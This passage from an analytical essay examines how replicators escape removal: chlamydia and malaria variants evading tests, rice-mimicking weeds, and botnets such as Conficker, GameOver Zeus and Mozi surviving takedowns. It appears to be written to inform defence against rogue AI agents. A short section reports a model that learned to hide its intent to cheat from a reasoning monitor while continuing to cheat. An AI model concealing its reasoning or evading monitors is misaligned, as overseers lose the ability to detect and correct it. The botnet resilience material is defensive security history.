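The variant probably had no advantage beyond escaping detection, although its high share in one county, Dalarna, led Herrmann and colleagues to wonder whether it did. It was later found to grow no better in the laboratory than ordinary chlamydia, and *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011) attributes its rapid spread to missed diagnoses and to its arrival among people who transmit chlamydia often. Its share also fell once laboratories could detect it, dropping from 56% in 2007 to 6.5% in 2015 in two counties that had used Roche tests.

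Equal detection alone would only have stopped the variant's share from rising. Instead, its odds fell by about 30% a year in the Roche counties and by about 17% a year in two Becton Dickinson counties, where the test had detected it all along. The variant may have a slight disadvantage that hasn't shown up in laboratory experiments. Or the new tests may have first cleared a backlog of old infections in the Roche counties, so that fewer cases then reached the rest of the country. Defenders who replace a failing detector can't count on a similar decline, especially if evasion doesn't put a replicator at a disadvantage. They would still have to remove the evaders that had built up.

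Responders who change their detection method should expect the number of known instances to jump. Sweden's reported chlamydia cases reached a record in 2007, after laboratories changed their tests, partly because the new tests found infections that the old ones had missed. Anyone who judged the new tests by the number of cases would have thought the tests had made matters worse.

Abbott and Roche redesigned their tests in 2008 to look for two targets each. Roche added a gene on the bacterium's main chromosome, while Abbott added a second part of the plasmid. Both new tests detect the Swedish variant. But Abbott's would miss a strain that had lost the whole plasmid, because both of its targets are there, so Roche's two targets are closer to being independent measures.

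In 2019, laboratories in Finland found a different variant that escaped a test from another company, Hologic. A single-letter change in the bacterium's genetic code was probably enough to escape the test. According to *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection*, the variant was already widespread in Norway, where the Hologic test accounted for about half of chlamydia testing. Norwegian laboratories that used the Hologic test promptly added a second test with a different target. In *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection*, Unemo, Hansen and colleagues (2019) report that the variant made up only 2 of 158 cases in Örebro, Sweden.

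The Hologic test gives a numerical reading, and the Finnish variant often produced a weak signal instead of none, so the laboratories could look for it among samples that fell just short of positive. A scan for replicators that reports only "found" or "not found" would discard such weak signals.

### A weed that came to look like rice

Rice farmers in Asia have traditionally weeded by hand, pulling up plants that look different from the crop. Barnyard grass usually sprawls and has red or purple stem bases, but some of it in rice paddies grows upright with green stems and compact leaves. Farmers can hardly tell these plants from rice, especially as seedlings. Biologists call this *Vavilovian mimicry*, after the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who proposed that weeding had produced such resemblances.

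Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) describes a test of this idea using the genomes of 328 barnyard grass samples from the Yangtze River basin. The mimics had less genetic variety than the others, as expected if they descend from the few plants that farmers overlooked. There were also signs of selection in parts of the genome containing 87 genes that may affect plant shape, including one that controls stem angle. The two forms separated about 1,000 years ago, during the Song dynasty, when the region's population was growing quickly and needed more rice.

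The genomes show that selection changed the plant's shape, but the evidence that hand weeding caused that selection is circumstantial. Farmers may have weeded more intensively under the Song, although nobody has measured this. A comparison with the United States adds a little support. Common barnyard grass is a major weed there, but the mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, the biologist Kenneth Olsen speculates that this is because American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand. American rice farming also has a much shorter history, which could also explain the difference.

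Farmers later adopted herbicides, which kill a weed whatever it looks like. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, a study of samples from 16 countries, reports that barnyard grass has since acquired several mutations that protect it from herbicides. A new removal method can therefore end the advantage of one kind of evasion and start selecting for another. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* raises the questions of whether the mimics are now losing their resemblance to rice, which is unknown, and whether that resemblance puts the weed at a disadvantage.

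Barnyard grass took many human generations to become hard for farmers to spot, while chlamydia took only a few years to escape a test. This may be partly because the grass had to change its posture, colour and leaves, whereas chlamydia needed only one deletion. A detector that responds to several unrelated features should take longer to evade than one that responds to a single feature.

McElroy writes in *Vavilovian Mimicry* that this kind of mimicry requires a model, a mimic and an "operator" that tells them apart, and that this operator can be a person, an animal or a machine. An automated scan that separates replicators from ordinary software would be an operator.

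### Software that hides from observers

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) explains that some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects that someone is analysing it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often continued to cheat.

Neither example required a shutdown or a growing population. People write the malware, and the model changed because its makers trained it against a monitor. But in both, as in the natural cases and Ofria's experiment with self-copying programs, the penalty fell on what an observer could see.

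### Where one test did not lead to escape

Health services in the Horn of Africa and Sweden relied on a single signal across large areas for years, and mostly treated people in whom they found it. Weeding by eye had much the same effect over centuries. But other places have done the same without a comparable result. African countries use HRP2 tests in huge numbers, yet *Systematic review of the status of pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletion*, which covers African studies up to 2019, gives deletion levels of 62% in Eritrea, 1.45% in Mozambique and 0.4% in Angola. The studies used different methods, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Testing policy also doesn't easily explain Gambella's low figure, since Tigray had the same policy and 13 times the rate. The Swedish chlamydia variant had scarcely spread beyond Sweden by 2008, although the Abbott and Roche tests were in wide use.

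One explanation is that no variant the test would miss had arrived. The Swedish variant seems to have arisen once and then spread through sexual contact, so a country with few links to Sweden could, by luck, use the same flawed test for years without consequences.

Another is that the test may have removed too few of the ordinary infections to matter. Suppose a fraction *q* of ordinary infections end because a test finds them, and everything else that ends an infection affects both forms equally. An infection that the test can't find then lasts, on average,

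1/(1 − *q*)

times as long as an ordinary one. If testing ends a fifth of ordinary infections, the evasive form lasts 1.25 times as long. If testing ends four-fifths, it lasts five times as long and has far more time to spread. Feleke and colleagues suggest that differences in how often people seek treatment, and in how widely tests are available, may explain some of the variation between places.

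For a replicator, the equivalent of *q* is the share of instances that disappear because of one scan. A campaign that relies heavily on its best detector makes *q* large, so it selects strongly for whatever that detector misses. Routine losses, such as owners replacing old machines, reduce *q* because they affect every instance.

Mixed infections may also help a test stay effective. Someone who carries both ordinary and HRP2-deleted parasites still tests positive, and treatment then attacks both. This helps less where most infected people carry only one strain, as in 88% of the infections that Feleke and colleagues sequenced. Deletions do seem to be more common where malaria spreads less and mixed infections are presumably rarer. But the team warns that this pattern could be an artifact, because laboratory methods also tend to miss a deleted strain when an ordinary one is present. Similarly,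 defenders who wipe a whole machine after finding one noisy instance would also remove any quiet instance on it, which they would miss if they deleted only the noisy one.

Relying on one signal is therefore best treated as a risk that depends on the supply of evasive variants and on how much of the removal depends on that signal. Fewer of the limits that protected Angola or Mozambique could apply to AI agents, because agents can differ in many ways from the start and may be able to share a method of hiding.

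The record of cases is also biased in both directions. Tests that fail attract more papers than tests that have worked for decades, so escape is probably rarer than the published cases suggest. But some tests that seem to work may be failing unnoticed. In each medical case here, people discovered the escape by checking with a different method: a microscope in Eritrea, a test for a second protein in Ethiopia and a test for a different gene in Halland. Without that check, Halland's laboratories would have recorded a 25% fall in chlamydia.

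## Worms and botnets that were attacked: case histories

Parasites and weeds adapt to removal without anyone planning it, but malware usually has an operator who can study a takedown, rewrite the program and release it again. The history of takedowns is therefore mostly a record of how operators respond to them. However, two large botnets, Conficker and Mozi, kept spreading for years without an active operator.

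### Conficker

The Conficker worm began spreading on 21 November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Every day, the infected machines all generated the same new list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. The worm's author could reach the botnet by registering any one of these names, so defenders had to block all 250.

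Researchers worked out how Conficker generated its lists of domain names, so they could register the names in advance. The security firm FireEye had tried this in late 2008 against another botnet, Srizbi, after the hosting company McColo went offline. FireEye ran out of money after about two weeks, and Srizbi's operators regained control. In early 2009, Microsoft, domain registries, researchers and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group to share the work. ICANN waived its fees, which made a long effort affordable.

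The author released new versions throughout this period.

| Version | First seen | What defenders had done | What the author changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 Nov 2008 | Released a patch in October | Attacked unpatched machines; used 250 domains a day |
| B | 29 Dec 2008 | Cut off a location file that version A downloaded | Built the file into the worm; added spread by USB drive and weak passwords |
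| B++ | 16 Feb 2009 | Announced on 12 February that they were blocking the domains | Added a way to update without contacting a domain |
| C | Late Feb 2009 | Registered the 250 daily domains | Raised the number to 50,000; added peer-to-peer updates |
| E | 7 Apr 2009 | Blocked the new domains from 1 April | Used the peer-to-peer channel to install spam software and fake antivirus software |

Selection can only spread features that some instances already have, and no instance of Conficker had a peer-to-peer channel until the author wrote one. Four days was probably too short to write B++ in response to the public announcement. But the author could have learned of the plan earlier, because defenders had been registering domains for weeks and a news article had mentioned the plan on 6 February. Some members of the group also worried that the author was reading their mailing list, which had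 at least 300 subscribers by late March.

The group mistakenly left a domain unregistered on both 10 and 17 March, and the author used the gaps to move more machines to version C, which eventually reached nearly a million. The group then had less than three weeks to arrange for registries in over 100 countries to block 50,000 names a day. It managed this by 1 April, when version C began to use the longer list.

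The longer list helped the author less than it seems. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single name that defenders missed would reach about 1% of the machines in a day. The author would have needed about 69 unblocked names to reach half of them. With the old list, one missed name was enough to reach every machine that was online. Some members of the group thought the 50,000 domains were a diversion and the peer-to-peer channel was the real threat. The author used that channel a week later, while the domains were still blocked.

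Version E, the author's last known release, removed itself on 3 May. The group considered its greatest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet, and its greatest failure was the infected machines that nobody cleaned. A year after the worm appeared, versions A and B were still on between 5 and 13 million computers.

Blocking the domains did not stop the worm from copying itself. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed almost six years of sinkhole records from 62 countries and found that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the blocking began. Infections then fell by a median of 37% a year, but nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

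Version C had the strongest defences against removal, but it declined faster than the older versions. The number of internet addresses with version C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while the number with A or B levelled off at about 6 million. Version C could update itself in new ways but did not infect new machines, so it could not replace the copies that owners removed.

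### How peer-to-peer botnets withstand partial removal

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a *peer list*, the addresses of some of the others. It contacts them regularly to exchange commands and addresses. If defenders remove some machines, the rest delete the dead addresses and learn new ones.

In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues tested how well the peer-to-peer botnets of the time could resist disruption. They tried isolating single machines by corrupting their peer lists. A machine behind a firewall or home router, which other machines could not contact, could stay cut off permanently unless it had a backup channel. One that accepted incoming connections recovered quickly, because its neighbours still had its address and sent it new peer addresses. Defenders therefore have to isolate nearly the whole network at once.

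Some botnets had further protection. In Sality, a network that installed other malware, each machine rated its neighbours by how reliably they answered, and defenders found it hard to displace those with good ratings. In the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which stole banking passwords, a machine that received no updates for seven days tried a set of fixed addresses and then a list of 1,000 domains that changed weekly. An attack on the peer-to-peer network alone would have worked only temporarily.

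Peer-to-peer botnets are vulnerable because their machines have to cooperate with unknown peers. No central authority confirms which machines belong to the network, so defenders can join it and spread the addresses of their own sinkholes. If the attack succeeds, each infected machine's peer list ends up containing no other working members of the botnet. Every botnet in the study was vulnerable to at least one form of disruption. However, all those still active used digital signatures to authenticate commands, so defenders could not simply order the machines to remove the malware.

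The same study shows how badly defenders can undercount a population. Over 24 hours, a program that asked known machines for their peer lists found 22,351 addresses for the larger Sality network. A *sensor*, a fake member that waited for others to contact it, recorded 912,090. Most machines can make outgoing connections but can't receive incoming ones, so they seldom appear in peer lists. Some of the addresses belonged to the same machine at different times, but that can't account for a fortyfold gap.

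Like index poisoning, these methods can only work against agents that contact one another.

### Kelihos

Kelihos, a peer-to-peer botnet that mainly sent spam, appeared in late 2010. Researchers believe it succeeded an earlier botnet, Waledac, which had succeeded Storm. Defenders redirected the first version to a sinkhole in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, but a third was running that month. In November 2012, Rossow and colleagues found 15,017 of the third version's addresses in one day. Their only method was to request peer lists, so the true number was probably much higher.

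The third version was surprisingly similar to the first two. It used effectively the same peer-to-peer protocol and structure, and Rossow and colleagues concluded that the same attack would work again. The operators often changed the encryption and other details, so researchers had to keep studying the program to prepare for the next attack. But the operators seem to have relied more on building new botnets than on making each one harder to take down.

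That strategy works as long as the operators are free and can infect new machines. Kelihos lasted until April 2017, when Spanish police arrested its operator, Peter Levashov, and the FBI took control of the network.

### GameOver Zeus

Zeus began in 2007 as a program that took orders from central servers, which defenders learned to track and block. The peer-to-peer version, later called GameOver Zeus, appeared in September 2011. In *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues describe this version as an apparent effort to withstand the blocking.

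Defenders tried to take over the new network several times and failed. One of the researchers involved told Krebs on Security (2014) that "we didn't fully understand it" at the time. By 2014, estimates of its size ranged from 500,000 to one million computers, according to the law firm Hunton. The operators used it to empty bank accounts and to install Cryptolocker, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom.

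*Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus* (Caldwell, 2014) describes the stages of the operation that succeeded. On 7 May 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied important command servers in Kiev and Donetsk. Prosecutors then obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, whom they accused of running the network, and court orders that let them redirect infected computers to a substitute server. On 30 May, police in seven countries began seizing the remaining servers while technical teams took over the network.

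CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014), an account by a security company that took part, explains why the operation had to attack three parts of the botnet at once. The teams spread their own peer list through the network, blocked the backup domains and took the operators' servers offline. The operators could have used any part left alone to regain control. They fought back over the weekend, but by Monday the authorities had freed more than 300,000 computers.

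This takedown combined measures that were more independent of each other than in most takedowns. Disabling the domains did not require access to the peer-to-peer network, and police could seize servers without disabling the domains or having access to the network. The defenders also knew how the backup worked before they started.

In July, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31% in about six weeks, compared with a median of 37% a year for Conficker. The easiest machines were probably cleaned first, so this rate may not have lasted. Asghari and colleagues called the operation "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. The two assessments differ partly over what counts as success.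 The operators lost the original network, but many of its machines remained infected and could have returned to criminal control if the defenders had stopped maintaining the substitute server.

Cleaning also mattered because a machine with one infection is often vulnerable to others. Asghari and colleagues compared six weeks of sinkhole records for GameOver Zeus and Conficker from late 2014. They found that 15% of the addresses with GameOver Zeus also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6% when they compared addresses day by day, which is less distorted by machines that change address.

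A new version of Gameover Zeus appeared on 10 July, six weeks after the takedown. According to Sophos' *Gameover Zeus Re-Emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability*, it had dropped the peer-to-peer network and used central servers, which it found through a new list of domains. Peters (2014), in *New GameoverZeuS Variant Found In The Wild*, notes that it was unclear whether the same people were running it. SC Magazine's *Infection rate from Zeus variant grows 1,879 percent* describes roughly twentyfold growth over the following weeks, though the variant had started from almost nothing. The new design made it easy to monitor, and researchers soon registered some of its domains to count the infections, as Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reports.

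### Emotet and Lumma

Emotet spread through spam, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines it infected. In January 2021, agencies from eight countries seized its command servers and used them to send every infected machine an update that removed the malware on 25 April. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes this as effectively wiping out the botnet.

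*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reported that new Emotet emails appeared on 15 November. Cisco Talos traced the botnet's return to the servers of another botnet, TrickBot, which made machines already infected with TrickBot download a new version of Emotet. The new botnet did not grow from Emotet instances that had survived removal. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point point out that TrickBot had itself survived a disruption attempt in October 2020. According to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*, researchers at the company AdvIntel attributed Emotet's return largely to the operators of Conti, a ransomware group that had been an Emotet customer.

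The removal had therefore eliminated the running instances but left the operators, the code and a partner botnet that could distribute it. When Emotet returned, it initially sent less spam than before, and NetSec.news reported that at least 246 infected devices were serving as command servers. The operators seem to have rebuilt this infrastructure from scratch, which may be why the return took almost ten months. Defenders could not have predicted the return by counting infected machines in the summer of 2021. They would also have had to watch for other malware that could deliver a stored copy.

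Lumma, a program that steals passwords but doesn't copy itself, recovered much faster. Criminals rent it from its developers. Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months, and in May 2025 Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized about 2,300 of its domains. By July, its activity was back near its earlier level. Its operators had moved much of their infrastructure to other hosting companies, including one in Russia. The domains were the easiest part for them to replace, and their customers still wanted the service.

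### Mozi

Mozi, which appeared in 2019, infects routers, video recorders and similar devices through old flaws and weak passwords. Each infected device stores the malware and passes it on directly, so the botnet needs no download server. In late 2023, someone, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, used the network to send an update that replaced Mozi with a harmless program. Observers widely described the result as a complete takedown.

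Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the network in 2025 and reported in *MoZombie* that it still had an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day. That was close to the 10,000 to 20,000 that other researchers counted in 2019 and the roughly 17,000 in 2022. No one seemed to be maintaining the network. The researchers found no new versions of the program or its instructions during the study, and the newest flaw the program used dated from 2022.

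Individual infections were brief, with a median of about ten hours and a mean of about two days. The number of infected devices stayed fairly steady, so the worm must have been infecting or reinfecting thousands a day. It kept finding vulnerable devices because some owners never patched theirs and others were perhaps connecting old models for the first time. A small group of long-lived devices also kept the network connected. Only 83 stayed active throughout the measurements, but 71% of the others had listed at least one of them as a neighbour.

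Mozi's survival did not require evasion. Its copies were still vulnerable to ordinary patching, and they persisted because nobody was doing enough of it.

The study also found a pattern that resembles selection. Five variants were circulating, which differed in traits such as the passwords they tried, and one became more common from about August 2025. Much of its increase came from networks in Pakistan, where one internet provider went from 4 infected addresses to 1,014. The researchers suspect that newly connected old devices caused the rise in Pakistan, but could not explain the variant's overall growth. The variant may have had an advantage on those devices, or may just have reached them first. Nothing suggests it was harder to remove.

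### Whether takedowns drove botnets to peer-to-peer designs

A common account is that defenders pushed criminals towards peer-to-peer botnets by shutting down central command servers. Conficker and Zeus fit this account well, since each gained a peer-to-peer channel after defenders had blocked its existing channel. The early botnet Nugache also moved over time from central chat servers to a peer-to-peer network.

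But many later operators still used central servers. The revived Zeus of July 2014 returned to central servers within weeks of the most prominent takedown of a peer-to-peer botnet. Emotet, TrickBot, BADBOX and Mirai also used them, and Mirai controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices at its peak. Mohammed and colleagues compared Mozi with a botnet that still had active operators in 2025 and distributed its malware from just seven servers.

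The division between centralized and peer-to-peer botnets is also less sharp than the account suggests. Of the eight peer-to-peer families that Rossow and colleagues describe, five also used central servers, for example to collect stolen data. Academics had published several designs for more resilient networks, but Rossow and colleagues knew of no real botnet that used them. Operators may not have needed them. A central system is simpler to build and control, and an operator who can replace a seized server in a few days has little reason to switch.

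The published record probably makes peer-to-peer botnets look more resilient than they are, because researchers can study a botnet that survives for years, while one that collapses after a single seizure may leave little more than a press release. Long survival also doesn't prove that a botnet's design was resilient. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived peer-to-peer families in 2012, yet Rossow and colleagues found that defenders could disrupt it fairly easily, so it may have lasted because nobody had seriously tried.

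Takedowns clearly led some operators to adopt peer-to-peer designs. The evidence does not show that they moved botnets in general in that direction.

### Worms that remove other worms

In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, someone released Welchia, a worm that entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic overwhelmed networks, disrupting Air Canada's check-in systems and an internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

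Most of the damage came from searching for machines, not from repairing them. Any counter-worm has to search somehow, and it will reach healthy machines as well as infected ones. The removals of Emotet and Mozi avoided this problem by using the botnet's own channel, so only infected machines received the program. This method requires controlling the operators' servers or being able to issue commands that the malware accepts.

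Removing malware remotely can also damage the machine it runs on. Rossow and colleagues note that many people consider remote removal unethical for this reason, but suggest that defenders may have to turn to it if future botnets resist everything else. The risk would be greater with the defensive AI agents that Clark proposes, because an agent that chooses its own methods is harder to test in advance than a fixed program such as Welchia.

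### Who made the changes

People added the new features that these botnets came back with. The delay ranged from days for Conficker to six weeks for GameOver Zeus and almost ten months for Emotet. The earlier calculation of the risk from redesign assumed one evasive release every 100 days, which falls within this range. But these are famous cases in which someone returned, so they can't show how often operators give up.

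Conficker's author and whoever moved Zeus to a peer-to-peer network responded to attacks by making their malware harder to remove. But the operators of Kelihos reused a design that defenders had already beaten twice, and a later version of Zeus was simpler than the one it replaced. Operators want to make money, and a cheap botnet that lasts six months may be a better investment than an expensive one that lasts for years. Selection would favor the cheap botnet only if it also left more copies.

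Conficker after 2009 and Mozi after 2023 come closest to showing what replicators do when nobody redesigns them. Both kept copying themselves for years, and neither is known to have produced a new way to evade removal. Their copies were nearly identical, so selection had little variation to act on. The set of machines they ran on did change. Asghari and colleagues concluded that the remaining Conficker infections were largely on machines that cleanup efforts did not reach. Removing them would have required better access to the machines' owners rather than a better removal program.

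Conficker stopped changing when its author stopped working on it, but an AI agent that can write and test code might redesign itself. Arresting an operator or seizing a server would then no longer stop the redesign.

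## Studies that measured the effects of takedowns

Several studies have measured the effects of takedowns using large datasets on spam, malware downloads and attacks. Activity often fell at first, but it rarely stayed down for more than a few months. The studies don't show that survivors became harder to remove, but they didn't follow them closely enough to rule it out.

### How long the effects last

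Edwards (2016), in *Evidence-based Cybersecurity*, studied 127 billion messages sent over ten years to a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody has ever used. Edwards estimated what share of customers' machines sent spam each week at each of 260 internet providers. This share can change enormously without a takedown. At one provider in Pakistan, it rose more than 800-fold in a week. Edwards therefore built a model to predict each provider's share, mainly from the previous week's, and checked whether the actual share differed from the prediction after each of 12 takedowns.

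| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Cut communications | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa, 2009 | Took over command servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac, 2010 | Cut communications | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com, 2010 | Operators closed it | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
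| Rustock, 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Cut communications | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos, 2011 | Cut communications | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant, 2012 | Cut communications | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp, 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, 2012 | Cut communications | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, 2013 | Cut communications | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Spam fell in the first week after six of the takedowns, but after six weeks it was lower in only three cases. The rises may have come from other spammers expanding at the time rather than from the takedowns. Some takedowns came so close together that Edwards could not separate their effects, so the figures for Bredolab, Coreflood and Grum each include the effect of the previous takedown.

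Police physically seized servers in only two cases, Bredolab and Rustock, and spam stayed lower after both. If the method made no difference, there would be a 1 in 22 chance that both were among the three lasting successes. That figure overstates the evidence, because Edwards noticed the pattern after seeing the results. The timing also makes the effect of the seizures hard to isolate. One came shortly before December 2010 and the other shortly after, and spam began a long decline that month, which Edwards attributes mainly to other measures, possibly including better filters.

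Police action against *booters*, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, provides more evidence on how long the effects of takedowns last. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Booters don't copy themselves, but police have seized them repeatedly, and researchers can count the attacks with decoy machines that attackers try to use. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of these counts. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation that began in December 2022.

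| Action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | Fewer attacks worldwide | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | A third fewer | At least 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% fewer | About six weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | Minimal | – |

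Takedowns of single booters had only short effects, and widely reported court cases had no consistent effect. A forum where many booters found their customers was a better target than any one booter. But larger takedowns didn't always have longer effects. Attacks recovered sooner after the December 2022 seizures, which hit 48 booters, than after the 2018 seizures, which took seven offline.

### How operators respond

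Over half of the booters that police seized in December 2022 returned, with a median delay of one day. All the booters seized in May 2023 returned, with a median delay of two days. However, the new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones.

The rise from just over half to all could reflect selection among operators. If less determined operators gave up after the first seizures, the second wave would have hit mostly those willing to rebuild. Vu and colleagues report that some operators left the market. But operators may also have prepared spare domains after the first wave, and 13 domains are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

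Criminologists describe two common responses to police action. In *displacement*, offenders change how, where or against whom they act to get around a measure. In *defiance*, they offend more in retaliation, usually because they consider the measure unjust.

In *Marked for Disruption* (2021), Ife, Shen and colleagues looked for both in download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software. The records cover one day a week for a year from October 2015, during which police and security companies acted against three malware operations.

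The network that delivered *Dridex*, malware that steals banking details, grew throughout a 60-day sinkhole operation and kept growing until about the end of February, then shrank. It also began to use more servers in the United States and Britain, the countries leading the operation. Ife and colleagues interpret this as defiance and displacement, but acknowledge that the sinkhole may have targeted different servers from those that delivered the malware, and that the operators may only have been recovering from an earlier arrest.

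Dorkbot is a family of worms that steal data and install other malware. After a sinkhole operation and seizure in December 2015, its network activity dropped sharply but briefly, with no visible long-term effect. Its main delivery server moved from country to country during the year. The moves look like displacement, but they had begun before the takedown.

Upatre installs other malware, including the banking trojan Dyre. After Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in November 2015, Upatre's activity fell for several weeks. In April 2016 it switched from email services to large numbers of automatically generated domains, and more kinds of malware began to deliver it. Ife and colleagues regard this as displacement, although the five-month gap makes the link to the arrests uncertain.

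A takedown can look successful in one place because the activity has moved elsewhere. Edwards found that six weeks after the Grum takedown, much less spam came from South America and more came from the rest of the world. Defenders who counted only South American machines would have wrongly concluded that the takedown had worked.

### Infrastructure that takedowns missed

Some botnets keep running because defenders never found all of their domains. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Beheading Hydras* (2013), looked for missed domains in three takedowns. They started with the domains that each takedown had targeted and used historical records to find others that had pointed to the same machines. They kept only those that known malware contacted or that had a poor automated reputation score. They then compared how often computers at a large North American internet provider looked up these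 domains and the ones that defenders had disabled.

If lookups of all the malware-linked domains are *r* times as frequent as lookups of the disabled ones, the takedown missed at least 1 − 1/*r* of the malware-linked traffic. The ratios therefore imply these minimum shares:

| Takedown | Malware-linked domains: ratio | Share missed | Low-reputation domains: ratio | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
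| Kelihos, 2011 | 0.9 | No minimum | 5.7 | At least 82% |
| Zeus, 2012 | 0.6 | No minimum | 2.2 | At least 55% |
| 3322.org, 2012 | 13.8 | At least 93% | 19.0 | At least 95% |

The 3322.org takedown clearly missed most of its target, because Microsoft took control of one domain provider while much of the malicious traffic went to domains elsewhere. The other low-reputation figures are less certain, since a bad reputation doesn't prove that a domain belonged to the botnet. Nadji and colleagues considered the Kelihos takedown largely successful. For Zeus, the ratio of low-reputation domains to domains listed in the court order was 3.9 in their main database but only 1.0 in another.

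A takedown that misses a domain can select for the bots that use it, even if nobody chose that domain for evasion. A bot's program contains the domains it contacts, so its copies inherit them. If the defenders' list omits one, the bots that use it survive, and a second takedown with the same list would fail against their descendants. Defenders can easily defeat this kind of evasion once they find the missing domain.

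Nadji and colleagues also tested malware from 45 active botnets to see how it reacted to losing its domains. The malware from 42 of them had no peer-to-peer channel or endless supply of generated domains to fall back on, so they concluded that defenders could probably disable these botnets by taking down their domains alone. Edwards objects that their study of past takedowns covered only two weeks around each event, too short to see operators set up new channels. Both can be right, because tests of the malware can't predict what its operator will do.

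### The spam that remained after McColo

In 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, cutting off the controllers of six major botnets. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply, but some of the provider's filters then became less useful, so the shutdown at first seems to have selected for evasion.

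One filter, which rejected messages to addresses that didn't exist, had stopped up to 900,000 messages on some days, but after the shutdown it stopped only about 50,000 a day. A blacklist of known senders also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. However, the combined share of spam that the provider rejected before the final content filter changed little. It was about 43% after the shutdown, within its earlier range of 32% to 56%.

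In a talk about the study, Clayton asked whether the lost spam had been "hard to block" or "easy to block". Microsoft's *Major spam operation goes offline, spam plummets* suggests that much of it was easy to block. Mail reaching Microsoft's servers fell by 40% in a day, but Microsoft delivered about as much mail to users as before. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, noted that reported declines ranged from 5% to 90%. It attributed the low figures to people who counted spam after some filters had already removed what was easy to block.

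The shutdown therefore increased the share of spam that could get past certain filters. The unaffected botnets kept working because their controllers were not at McColo. Their ability to avoid the filters played no part, so this was not selection for evasion in the sense that matters for a shutdown campaign. A takedown can still make an evasive trait more common if the trait happens to correlate with whatever protects the survivors. A detector could then work less well after a takedown, even though nothing has evolved to evade it.

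The shutdown also did not remove any infections. When McColo regained a connection for a few hours, Spamhaus saw its bots send spam again. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) reports that total spam later returned to its previous level. If the same botnets had found new hosts, the easily blocked spam would have returned with them. Clayton's records end 13 days after the shutdown, so they can't show whether the change in the mix of spam lasted.

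### Few events and no control group

All these studies compare periods before and after a takedown, and other events can cause a change between the two. Collier and colleagues explain that practical and ethical problems rule out randomly assigning police action. The studies also cover few takedowns, with 12 in Edwards's study and three each in those by Ife's and Nadji's teams.

Police also choose their targets deliberately. In 2022 they selected the largest booters, using weekly rankings that some of Vu's team helped compile. A booter at the top of such a ranking may be having an unusually good month and would probably decline even without a takedown. Measuring the effect on the whole market avoids this problem, but it can't show how a typical small booter would respond.

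From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements that warned people looking for booters that attacks were illegal. Only people in Britain saw them, so other countries served as a comparison group. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. A worldwide change in the booter market would not explain this difference, so the evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the takedowns.

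A takedown can also change what researchers can measure. Vu's team hosted the pages that replaced the seized booters, so they could count visitors precisely, but only after the seizures. For earlier traffic they used estimates from the company Similarweb, which were lower than the precise counts but rose and fell with them fairly closely.

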